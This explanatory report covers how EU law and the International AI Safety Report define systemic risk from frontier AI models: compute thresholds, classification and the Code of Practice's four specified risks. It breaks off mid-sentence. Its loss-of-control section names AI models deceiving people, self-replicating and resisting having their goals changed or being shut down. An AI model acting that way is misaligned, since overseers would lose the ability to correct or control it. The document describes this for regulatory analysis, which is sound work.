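# Systemic risk from frontier AI models: how laws define it and what evidence there is for it

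## What is systemic risk, and how did the term reach AI law?

Systemic risk is a term from finance for the danger that trouble in one institution spreads until the whole financial system fails. It entered AI law in 2024 with the European Union's AI Act, which puts special duties on companies whose AI models carry "systemic risk". In the Act, the term means, roughly, a danger of very large harm that comes from the abilities of the most capable models. California law has a narrower version, called "catastrophic risk". Regulators, developers and researchers use "systemic risk" to mean different things, which explains some of their disagreement about how serious the danger is.

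### Models, hazards and incidents

The laws concern general-purpose AI models. An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. Unlike a spam filter, which does one job, a general-purpose model can draft letters, translate, find errors in code and summarise medical papers, and other companies can build it into their own products. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it, which adds things like a chat window and content filters. This distinction matters in EU law. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of the AI Act's definitions, applies "systemic risk" to models and "serious incident", meaning an event with grave harm, to systems.

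A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because a rival has released a better one.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and probably a weakening one, because Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it compute for longer while it answers.

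People often confuse the terms hazard, risk, harm, incident and near miss. A loose roof tile above a pavement is a hazard, meaning something with the potential to cause harm. The risk is the chance that the tile falls on somebody, combined with how badly it would hurt them. The tile therefore poses a greater risk above a school gate than above a locked yard, although the hazard is the same. If it falls and breaks a woman's collarbone, the fall is the incident and the broken bone is the harm. If it lands a metre behind her, that is a near miss, meaning that an incident could have happened but did not.

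Both the European Commission's text and the glossary by Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of probability and severity, without specifying how to combine them. People usually multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills a hundred people then equals a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills one, because both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year. But the smaller accident would probably happen within a decade or so, while the larger one would probably not happen in a lifetime. Most of the dangers that AI legislators have in mind when they write about large-scale harm resemble the larger accident.

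Official definitions of an incident differ slightly. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". In the OECD wording that the blog beSpacific reproduces, an incident can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment, even if the AI system led to the harm only indirectly. The British trade association techUK quotes the OECD as defining a serious hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. On that wording, a loose roof tile and a tile that has just fallen and missed a woman both count as hazards. This misses a useful distinction, because the second tile has shown that tiles on that roof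 do fall.

Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, include near misses. Their glossary has no entry for "incident", but its entry for "incident reporting" covers failures and misuse that were only potentially harmful. Two officials using different definitions could therefore both count the same year's AI incidents correctly and reach different totals. Other industries have already had to settle such questions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It discusses the reporting of near misses, and its seven dimensions for describing a reporting system include the degree to which a risk has materialised.

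### From bank runs to online platforms

The word "systemic" came from the study of banks, where one bank's failure can harm others that had no part in its mistake. When a bank cannot pay its debts, the banks that lent to it lose money. Depositors elsewhere, who cannot tell a sound bank from an unsound one, may withdraw their savings. Banks that run short of cash then sell assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of the assets other banks hold.

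Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace the term's history in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. It gained prominence after the Great Depression, when local bank failures had set off others across the financial system. It became more clearly defined in the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s, and entered policy most notably with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990. They count Kaufman and Scott's definition among the most cited: "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz put more emphasis on how one event can set off a chain of losses from institution to institution. In 2010, EU legislators defined systemic risk in the regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the financial system, as a risk of disruption in the financial system with the potential for serious consequences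 for the internal market and the real economy.

A risk is systemic in the bankers' sense when one failure can cause others, not merely when the loss is large. If a bank loses billions to fraud but its creditors and rivals carry on as before, economists call the loss idiosyncratic. Similarly, a falling roof tile that kills a passer-by would be systemic only if it loosened tiles on the next roof, and those loosened others in turn.

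In 2022 EU legislators carried the term over to the internet. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) obliges the providers of very large online platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, any systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The legislators never defined the term. They listed four categories instead, which Hacker and colleagues set out:

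- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence.

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads even this list as open-ended, so that further risks can be added case by case. In practice it covers a wide range of risks. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* reports a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the key systemic risks. UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a notice from Poland's communications regulator about the first official EU report on the subject, gives other examples, including child sexual abuse material, the addictiveness of social media, and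 dangerous or counterfeit toys and cosmetics.

Unlike a bank run, the collapse of one counterfeit toy seller does not spread to the others. Counterfeit toys seem to count as a systemic risk because a platform with tens of millions of users can put them in front of a great many children at once. By this point, a risk could be called systemic largely because of its reach, whereas the financial definitions had emphasized contagion. Hacker and colleagues complain that people often treat systemic risk as something one knows when one sees it, and that this loose notion gives companies and regulators little practical guidance.

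### The AI Act and a rival meaning

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems largely by their intended use, so software for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a video game. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it fitted this scheme badly. During negotiations in 2023, legislators added separate rules for such models and borrowed the term "systemic risk" for the dangers that justify the heavier set of duties. They adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*).

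This time the legislators defined the term. The definition mainly requires that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on them. This resembles the financial idea in that a flaw in one model can spread to hundreds of applications, but no system has to collapse. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, point out the difference from finance and take the Act's term to mean large-scale risks to society. The financial idea of a chain reaction does appear in the Act's explanatory recitals, as the last in a long list of examples.

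Reading the term this broadly produces a long list of systemic risks. Uuk and colleagues screened 1,781 documents, kept 86, and identified 13 categories in them, ranging from loss of control and warfare to discrimination, environmental damage and harm to animals. The list is broad partly because their search terms included "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact" alongside "systemic risk", and because they set out to record what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible. The categories show the range of large-scale harms that scholars have described, but they are not evidence that those 13 dangers exist.

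Scholars also disagree about whether the two EU laws share one concept of systemic risk. Palumbo thinks there may be very little difference in practice, because both laws aim at large-scale effects on much the same interests, and because a recital of the AI Act generally lets a platform's compliance with the Digital Services Act count for the AI models embedded in it. Hacker and colleagues find the AI Act's concept narrower, since it covers only risks tied to the most advanced models, a condition with no counterpart for platforms. Palumbo makes a good case that the laws protect much the same interests, but they impose duties on different grounds. A platform acquires duties through the size of its audience, while a model developer can acquire them with hardly any customers, as Palumbo also notes.

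Hacker and colleagues would prefer to bring the term closer to its original meaning. If hundreds of companies use the same language model for hiring, lending and content moderation, a systematic bias in that model distorts decisions at all of them. If financial firms use different models trained on similar data, the models may all react alike under stress and amplify market swings. Hacker and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and illustrative cases, but do not estimate how likely such failures are. The AI Act's definition is an awkward fit for the danger they describe, because the model behind all those products has to be widely used but need not be advanced.

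Bengio and colleagues use the term differently again, for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. The 2026 edition of their report discusses two such risks: effects on jobs, and the weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Their other two classes of risk from general-purpose AI are malicious use and malfunctions. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Governments commissioned the report series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts, some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the 2026 edition.

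The glossary defines systemic risks as coming from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The AI Act requires the risk to be specific to capabilities, so the two definitions nearly exclude each other. A footnote mentions that the EU uses the term differently, but this understates the difference.

The EU's Code of Practice and Bengio and colleagues apply the term "systemic risk" to different dangers. The Code is voluntary, and model providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory of its safety chapter must assess four systemic risks, one of which covers a terrorist group using a model to help it grow and spread a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues class that as malicious use, along with two other risks on the Code's list, cyberattacks and manipulation. They put the fourth, loss of control, under malfunctions.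 Neither of the two topics they class as systemic is on the Code's list.

The classes overlap slightly. The report's glossary describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control themselves, and that looks a lot like an effect of widespread deployment. The 2026 edition also covers fewer topics than its predecessor, which also dealt with bias, privacy and environmental damage, so its two systemic topics are not a complete list.

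| Setting | What makes a risk systemic | A biological attack aided by a model | Widespread job losses from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Failure spreads from one institution through the financial system | Only if it disrupted the financial system | Only if they disrupted the financial system |
| Digital Services Act | No definition; a list of broad harms linked to very large platforms and search engines | Only so far as such a service contributed to it | Not on the list |
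| AI Act and Code of Practice | Large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | Yes | Arguable under the Act; not among the Code's four dangers |
| Bengio and colleagues | Harm results from widespread deployment across society and the economy | No; they class it as malicious use | Yes |

Job losses arguably count as a systemic risk under the AI Act because its definition includes negative effects on "society as a whole". Palumbo thinks that phrase is broad enough to cover unemployment and inequality, even when they are hard to trace to a particular model.

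Two disputes follow from this. The first is about what the definitions cover and what they should cover. The heavy duties could apply only to rare disasters that the strongest models might help cause, or also to the slower damage that an older, widely used model does to many people at once. The word "systemic" will not settle this, since each side can cite a respectable definition.

The other dispute is about what a record without disasters shows. The owner can point out that no tile has ever hit anyone. The neighbour may answer that the roof is new, that it has not been through a proper storm, and that nobody checks the pavement for broken pieces. Both can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether to call a roofer. Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may turn out to be useless or harmful, but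 rules that wait for conclusive evidence may come after the damage.

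## How does the EU AI Act define systemic risk, and which models does it cover?

EU legislators chose to act before the evidence was conclusive. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in a way that can apply before anyone has been harmed, and Articles 51 and 52 determine which models have that risk under the Act. In practice, the main test is how much compute was used to train the model.

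### What makes a risk systemic

In the official text on the European Commission's website, a risk is systemic if:

- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
- it has a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society;
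- it "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

A risk apparently has to meet all three conditions. The market condition can be met through either reach or negative effects, so a model with an enormous number of users could meet this condition, and so could a model with few users that might help somebody start an epidemic. The negative effects need to involve only one of the protected interests, so a danger to public health counts even if it doesn't affect fundamental rights.

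The grammar of the definition leaves some doubt about whether every systemic risk must be able to propagate. In the official text, only a comma precedes "that can be propagated", so the phrase may describe the risk as a whole or only the negative effects. If it describes only the negative effects, a risk that affects the market through a model's reach need not be able to spread. Hacker and colleagues treat propagation as a condition for every systemic risk. They quote the sentence with an extra "and" before the phrase, which makes their reading seem better supported than it is, but they are probably right. They report that the Code of Practice also lists propagation among the essential characteristics of systemic risk, and it is hard to think of a model with enormous reach whose faults could not spread.

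The value chain is the series of companies between a model's developer and the people who use the finished products. Hacker and colleagues call the spread of a risk along this chain "vertical", in contrast to the "horizontal" spread of a post among a platform's users. For example, suppose a model tends to write insecure code and hundreds of firms build programming assistants on it. The same weakness then turns up in all the online shops and payment systems that their customers build with those assistants.

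A single attack with a pathogen is harder to fit under this condition, because the attack does not spread from one product to the next. The condition makes more sense if it refers to the spread of the risk, since every product built on the model, and every copy of the model, may offer another attacker the same help.

### Dangers specific to the best models

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Legislators did not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or how close a model must come to the best one to match it. On a strict reading, only a handful of models would qualify at any time.

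The word "specific" is harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues find at least three ways to read it, and which dangers the law covers depends on the reading. The table shows how each reading applies to two dangers, assuming both meet the other conditions.

| What "specific" could mean | Help with building a biological weapon | Discrimination by hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models pose this kind of danger | Not systemic, because weaker models pose it too | Not systemic, because weaker models pose it too |
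| The danger is significantly greater in the most advanced models | Systemic if the best models help an attacker significantly more | Systemic only if the best models make the problem significantly worse |
| The danger comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, even one they share with weaker models | Systemic | Systemic |

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the one based on greater danger prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, since both can be higher or lower. They add that the Commission's guidelines for model providers are based on the assumption that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities, so ordinary abilities such as writing text don't count.

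They also rely on the Act's *Recital 110*, according to which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. But the recital's examples include harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and threats to privacy. Much older and weaker models pose those dangers, so the recital also gives some support to the broad reading.

If Hacker and colleagues are right, a risk can be high in absolute terms and still not count as systemic because it is about equally high in weaker models, a consequence they acknowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small terrorist group has a 1% chance of making a working biological weapon on its own, a 2% chance with last year's models, and a 6% chance with this year's best one. The chance is three times as high with the best model as with the older ones, so the best model's risk would count as systemic. If last year's models had already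 raised the chance to 5.5%, the best model would add very little and its risk might not count as systemic, even though the group would be far more dangerous with either model than with none.

### The market condition, and harm that has not happened

The Act requires an effect on the "Union market", which seems strange at first for a law about epidemics and cyberattacks. Hacker and colleagues suspect that the phrase comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets legislators harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. They point out that the Digital Services Act is based on the same article but has no such condition.

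If "market" means only buying and selling, the definition might exclude some serious harms. A model that systematically marks down job applicants from one ethnic group violates their rights, but its effect on the economy may be diffuse and hard to prove. Hacker and colleagues therefore prefer to read the Union market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, so that large-scale damage to those rights counts as damage to the market. They admit that this reading is uncertain, because the wording still seems to require a separate market impact.

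One defence of the clause is that it lists effects on fundamental rights among the causes of a market impact, which would be odd if legislators had meant to exclude such effects. Recital 110 also describes a wide range of dangers without mentioning the market. An epidemic, or a cyberattack that shut down a power grid, would disrupt the market however the clause is read. The confusion that Hacker and colleagues describe is real, but it is mostly about whether the clause covers discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. It gives a developer little basis for arguing that the more violent dangers fall outside the definition.

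The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, so past harm is enough but isn't required. A manufacturer of drain cleaner can foresee that a small child might drink it, and ought to fit a safety cap before any child does. Similarly, a model can pose a systemic risk even if no one has used it to hurt anybody, so a clean record alone doesn't take it outside the definition.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risks as risks that "can have" a significant impact, so the effect on the market need not already exist. The Act's phrase "having a significant impact" could suggest that it must, but the Commission's reading is surely better, since an effect that is only foreseeable cannot yet have disrupted anything. By contrast, the definition of a serious incident requires that an AI system has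 directly or indirectly led to harm.

The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable" or set a probability threshold for it. The word "reasonably" presumably excludes a harm if nobody can describe a plausible way it could happen. It does not exclude unlikely harms, so a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening may still be foreseeable. Regulators and developers can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a harm is reasonably foreseeable.

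### How a model gets its classification

The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models, so a developer must first determine whether its model is one. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both criteria but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

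Under *Article 51*, a model counts as having systemic risk if an evaluation with suitable technical tools finds that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't name a particular test for those capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* notes that compute is the most concrete of several ways to identify models with systemic risk.

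Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. These are roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations while the training program works out how to correct the error.

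Two language models that Meta released in 2024 fall on opposite sides of the line. The smaller has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model is at 63% of the threshold and the larger is at nearly four times that threshold. Accordingly, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI (2024)*, which surveyed experts about safety measures, named Llama 3.1 405B among the models that were likely in scope, together with versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Whether a model exceeds the threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. The 70-billion-parameter model would also have exceeded it if trained on about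 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

The formula probably gives too low a figure, because it covers only the main training run. In the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, training compute also includes the computation used for fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and for generating synthetic data, such as practice problems written by another model. A developer whose estimate falls just below the threshold therefore has to add these. The recital covers only computation used to improve a model before deployment, so the computation used later to answer customers' questions apparently does not count, although using more of it can make the same model considerably more capable.

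### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model having high-impact capabilities, actual or presumed, or of it becoming known that the model will have them. A company partway through a training run that will end at 3 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to report the model before anyone can test its final version.

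The provider can contest the classification when it sends the notification, but it must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

It is unclear what kind of rebuttal could succeed. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities alone should not be enough for classification, since a very capable model might be harmless if it has near-perfect guardrails, the measures that stop it from answering dangerous requests. Taken literally, Article 51 makes capabilities enough, because it classifies a model that meets "any" of the conditions. Allowing providers to rebut the classification arguably gives Hacker and colleagues much of what they want. But according to Technology's Legal Edge, in *European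 Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects a provider to base its case on the model's capabilities. A company with a huge but mediocre model would then have a better chance than one with a highly capable model and excellent guardrails. That seems sensible where people can remove the guardrails, a possibility that Recital 110 lists among the factors affecting risk.

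The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and the number of its business customers and other users. Hacker and colleagues observe that only one of the criteria concerns compute.

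*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk (2026)* applies this procedure to a model for designing proteins. ESM3's developers used about 10^24 FLOP to train it, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because of its specific type of input and output. The argument about the threshold is sound, since the Commission can designate models that fall below it. It is less clear whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can only simulate weather or physical systems, and a protein model might seem similarly narrow. The guidelines allow for exceptions, but somebody would have to show that ESM3 can competently do a wide range of tasks. A biology model could therefore, in principle, pose a severe danger and still fall outside these rules because it is too specialised.

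A provider whose model the Commission has designated as having systemic risk can request a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 does not give the same right to a provider whose model was classified because it crossed the compute threshold. The Commission must also keep a public list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

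These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026.

### Has the threshold changed?

The threshold is the same as in 2024. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned. In the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July, Article 51 still has the figure of 10^25, and neither Article 51 nor Article 52 is marked as amended.

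The Commission can change the figure without a new act of Parliament. Article 51 requires it to adjust the thresholds through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. By 27 July 2026 it had not changed the figure. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. It also reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

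### Do these rules pick out the dangerous models?

Tens of models cannot all be among "the most advanced" in any ordinary sense. As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers models that were impressive in 2023 but are now middling. Better training methods also let developers produce strong models with less compute, and some of those may stay below the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to exclude the middling models, it would miss more of the efficient ones. If it lowered the threshold to cover the efficient ones, it would also cover many more harmless models.

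Hacker and colleagues add that compute doesn't measure how people use a model. A small model built into a hospital network or a power grid may affect public safety more than a very large one that few people have installed. They see this as a reason to doubt any approach that defines systemic risk mainly by size.

In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it as the most suitable criterion for now because it is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It makes this argument about the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, where it wants to limit the burden on the many smaller companies that have to check whether the rules apply to them. The argument is weaker at 10^25 FLOP, because the few companies that can afford to train such models should also be able to pay for proper tests of what the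 models can do.

A better defence of the threshold is that it can be applied early, whereas the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release, according to Recital 111. The threshold seems reasonable as a signal for the Commission to look more closely. It is a poor measure of danger, and the legislators did not quite treat it as one, since they let providers rebut the presumption, let the Commission designate other models, and required the figure to be kept up to date. How well those corrections work depends on whether the Commission uses them.

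Hacker and colleagues object to the definition itself, because a model drops out of the most advanced group once competitors release something better, even though its risks and uses have not changed. They call this the "moving target problem". They add that if progress stalls and many models become about equally good, it will be hard to tell which ones count as the most advanced.

One defence of the moving definition is that an older model gives an attacker little he couldn't get from a better one, but this holds only if the better model is equally available. A developer might keep its newest model behind strict guardrails while anyone can download last year's model and strip out its protections. The older model is then the attacker's best tool, even though the definition no longer covers it.

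In practice, the compute threshold reduces the problem. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP stays above the threshold after a rival overtakes it, so the presumption still applies. The problem would become more serious if the Commission raised the threshold, because a generation of older models could then lose their presumed status at once.

Hacker and colleagues propose separating two questions that the Act combines. Legislators could define systemic risk by the scale of the harm and its ability to spread, whichever model it comes from. They could then decide, as a matter of policy, which developers must carry the heavier duties, using compute, test results, release date or company size. This would let them spare small firms without implying that only the most advanced models can do large-scale damage. Hacker and colleagues give the counterexample of image models far from the frontier that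 people use to make fake nude pictures of real women and children. The proposal is persuasive as legal drafting, but it would burden developers, who might have to assess dangers such as discrimination and false information that the present wording arguably leaves out.

### Where a model's reach comes in

The Act is inconsistent about models that are widely used but not especially capable. Under Recital 111, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, no matter how many people use the model. Article 51 falls between the two, because the Commission may designate a model if its "impact" is equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

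Annex XIII also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption is much weaker than the one for compute, because it is only one factor the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model. In the Digital Services Act, by contrast, audience size is the main test.

Suppose that 50,000 European companies use a cheap, ordinary model to answer customers and sort job applications. The recital and Annex XIII suggest that the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the provider might reply that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The Commission could reasonably cite the words "or an impact" in Article 51. But if the Commission won,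 the provider would have to assess and reduce systemic risks even though the definition implies that its model poses none. Legislators could remove this contradiction by making a model's reach a separate ground for the duties, with its own threshold and a matching definition of risk.

Compute would still be a useful measure, because users can be counted only after people have started using a model, and the count would miss a powerful model with few users. User counts are better suited to harms such as discrimination, which becomes large-scale through widespread use, than to biological attacks, for which a capable model with a dozen customers may be enough.

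### Precaution and discretion

Some critics object to the whole category. Hacker and colleagues summarise work by Kutterer and by Keller and colleagues that compares the AI Act with financial regulation. This work finds that the Act's label of systemic risk has more to do with precaution under uncertainty than with identified threats to a system. Griffin argues that legislators combined technical risk, social risk and uncertainty in one concept, which makes the concept hard to measure. On this view, a developer has legal duties because nobody can be sure that its model is safe.

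This description is fair, but it is a weaker criticism than it sounds. Legislators wrote "reasonably foreseeable" because they wanted the law to apply before harm occurs. Providers of models in this category must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion, but classification does not ban a model. Uncertainty is a better reason for requiring tests than for imposing a ban. This argument is weaker if test results never lead to a model being removed from the category, because the precaution would then be permanent.

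The vagueness is harder to excuse. "Significant", "most advanced", "reasonably foreseeable" and "at scale" all leave room for judgement, mostly by the Commission, which also has the exclusive power to enforce these rules. According to Hacker and colleagues' summary, Palumbo worries about how much political discretion this grants and to whom, and contrasts the EU's digital laws with financial regulation, where authorities have clearer mandates and sets of indicators. Developers can contest a classification, and the Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means. A developer can calculate fairly exactly where its model stands relative to the compute threshold. But until the Court rules, whether a model qualifies because it is popular or unusually good at biology depends on how the Commission interprets these terms.

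## Which dangers does the EU treat as systemic?

The Code of Practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must assess all four for each of its models with systemic risk, and must also look for other systemic risks itself.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists the dangers treated as systemic in an appendix, along with the criteria that are supposed to determine which ones are included. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the chapter and published it in July 2025.

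### From a definition to a list

Appendix 1 begins with five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These are the interests Article 3(65) of the AI Act protects, so they exclude almost nothing. The examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent.

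To count as systemic, a risk must have three essential characteristics, which are the Act's own conditions: it must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and propagate across the value chain. Samwald and colleagues require the impact itself to propagate, which the impact of a biological attack hardly does. They still put such attacks on the mandatory list, so they presumably did not mean the condition to be read that literally.

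Six contributing characteristics also help a developer decide whether a risk is systemic:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or appears only in the most capable models;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- the harm can happen faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks;
- the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

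The chapter has no rule about how many of these characteristics a risk needs. Chain reactions, which are central to systemic risk in finance, are just one of the six. An engineered epidemic would have nearly all of them, since a handful of people could start it and nobody could undo the deaths. Biased hiring software has reach, but its harm builds slowly, and many employers must adopt it before the damage is large. The criteria therefore fit sudden disasters better than gradual harm.

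The appendix also lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 features of a model or its surroundings. A propensity is something a model tends to do, not just something it can do. For example, a model may be able to write convincing lies but rarely do so unless asked. The surroundings matter because the same model is more dangerous if it can operate a power station, if millions of people use it, or if attackers can easily remove its guardrails.

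### The four specified risks

Samwald and colleagues describe the four "specified systemic risks" as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. It might make them much easier for malicious people to design, acquire or release, or make the resulting harm much greater.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include aims that differ from what people intended, deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and the ability to improve AI models without human help.
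- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. It might find flaws in software automatically, write the code that exploits them, or run many attacks at once.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Long conversations and personalised messages are a particular concern, especially where people cannot tell that anyone is influencing them.

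The descriptions of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all include the word "significantly", as in "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". This suggests that the main issue is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For example, a chatbot that repeats dangerous information from a chemistry textbook adds little risk. The description of loss of control has no such comparison, since that risk comes from the model itself and has no earlier level to compare against.

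### Two ways to identify a risk

The four specified risks go on every signatory's list automatically. A developer cannot leave one out by arguing that it fails the essential characteristics.

The developer has to identify any other systemic risks itself. It first lists risks that might be systemic, using the five types and their examples. It considers what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

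At this stage a developer could drop discrimination from its list by arguing that weaker models discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It must describe its process in a report to the AI Office, which can challenge the reasoning. The public may never see that reasoning, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

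### Cyber offence, step by step

A developer's new model might, for example, be good at finding flaws in software. Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the developer would start by writing scenarios. In one, a small criminal gang uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals use for patient records. The model writes the code to exploit it, and the gang attacks all the hospitals in one night, which it could not have done by hand.

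The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, required at least one scenario for each risk, describing the path to harm and the sources of the risk. The final text requires only "appropriate" scenarios, so developers have more freedom to decide how many to write and how detailed to make them.

Next comes the analysis. The developer gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and what rival models can already do. It then tests the model, and Samwald and colleagues set fairly demanding conditions for this:

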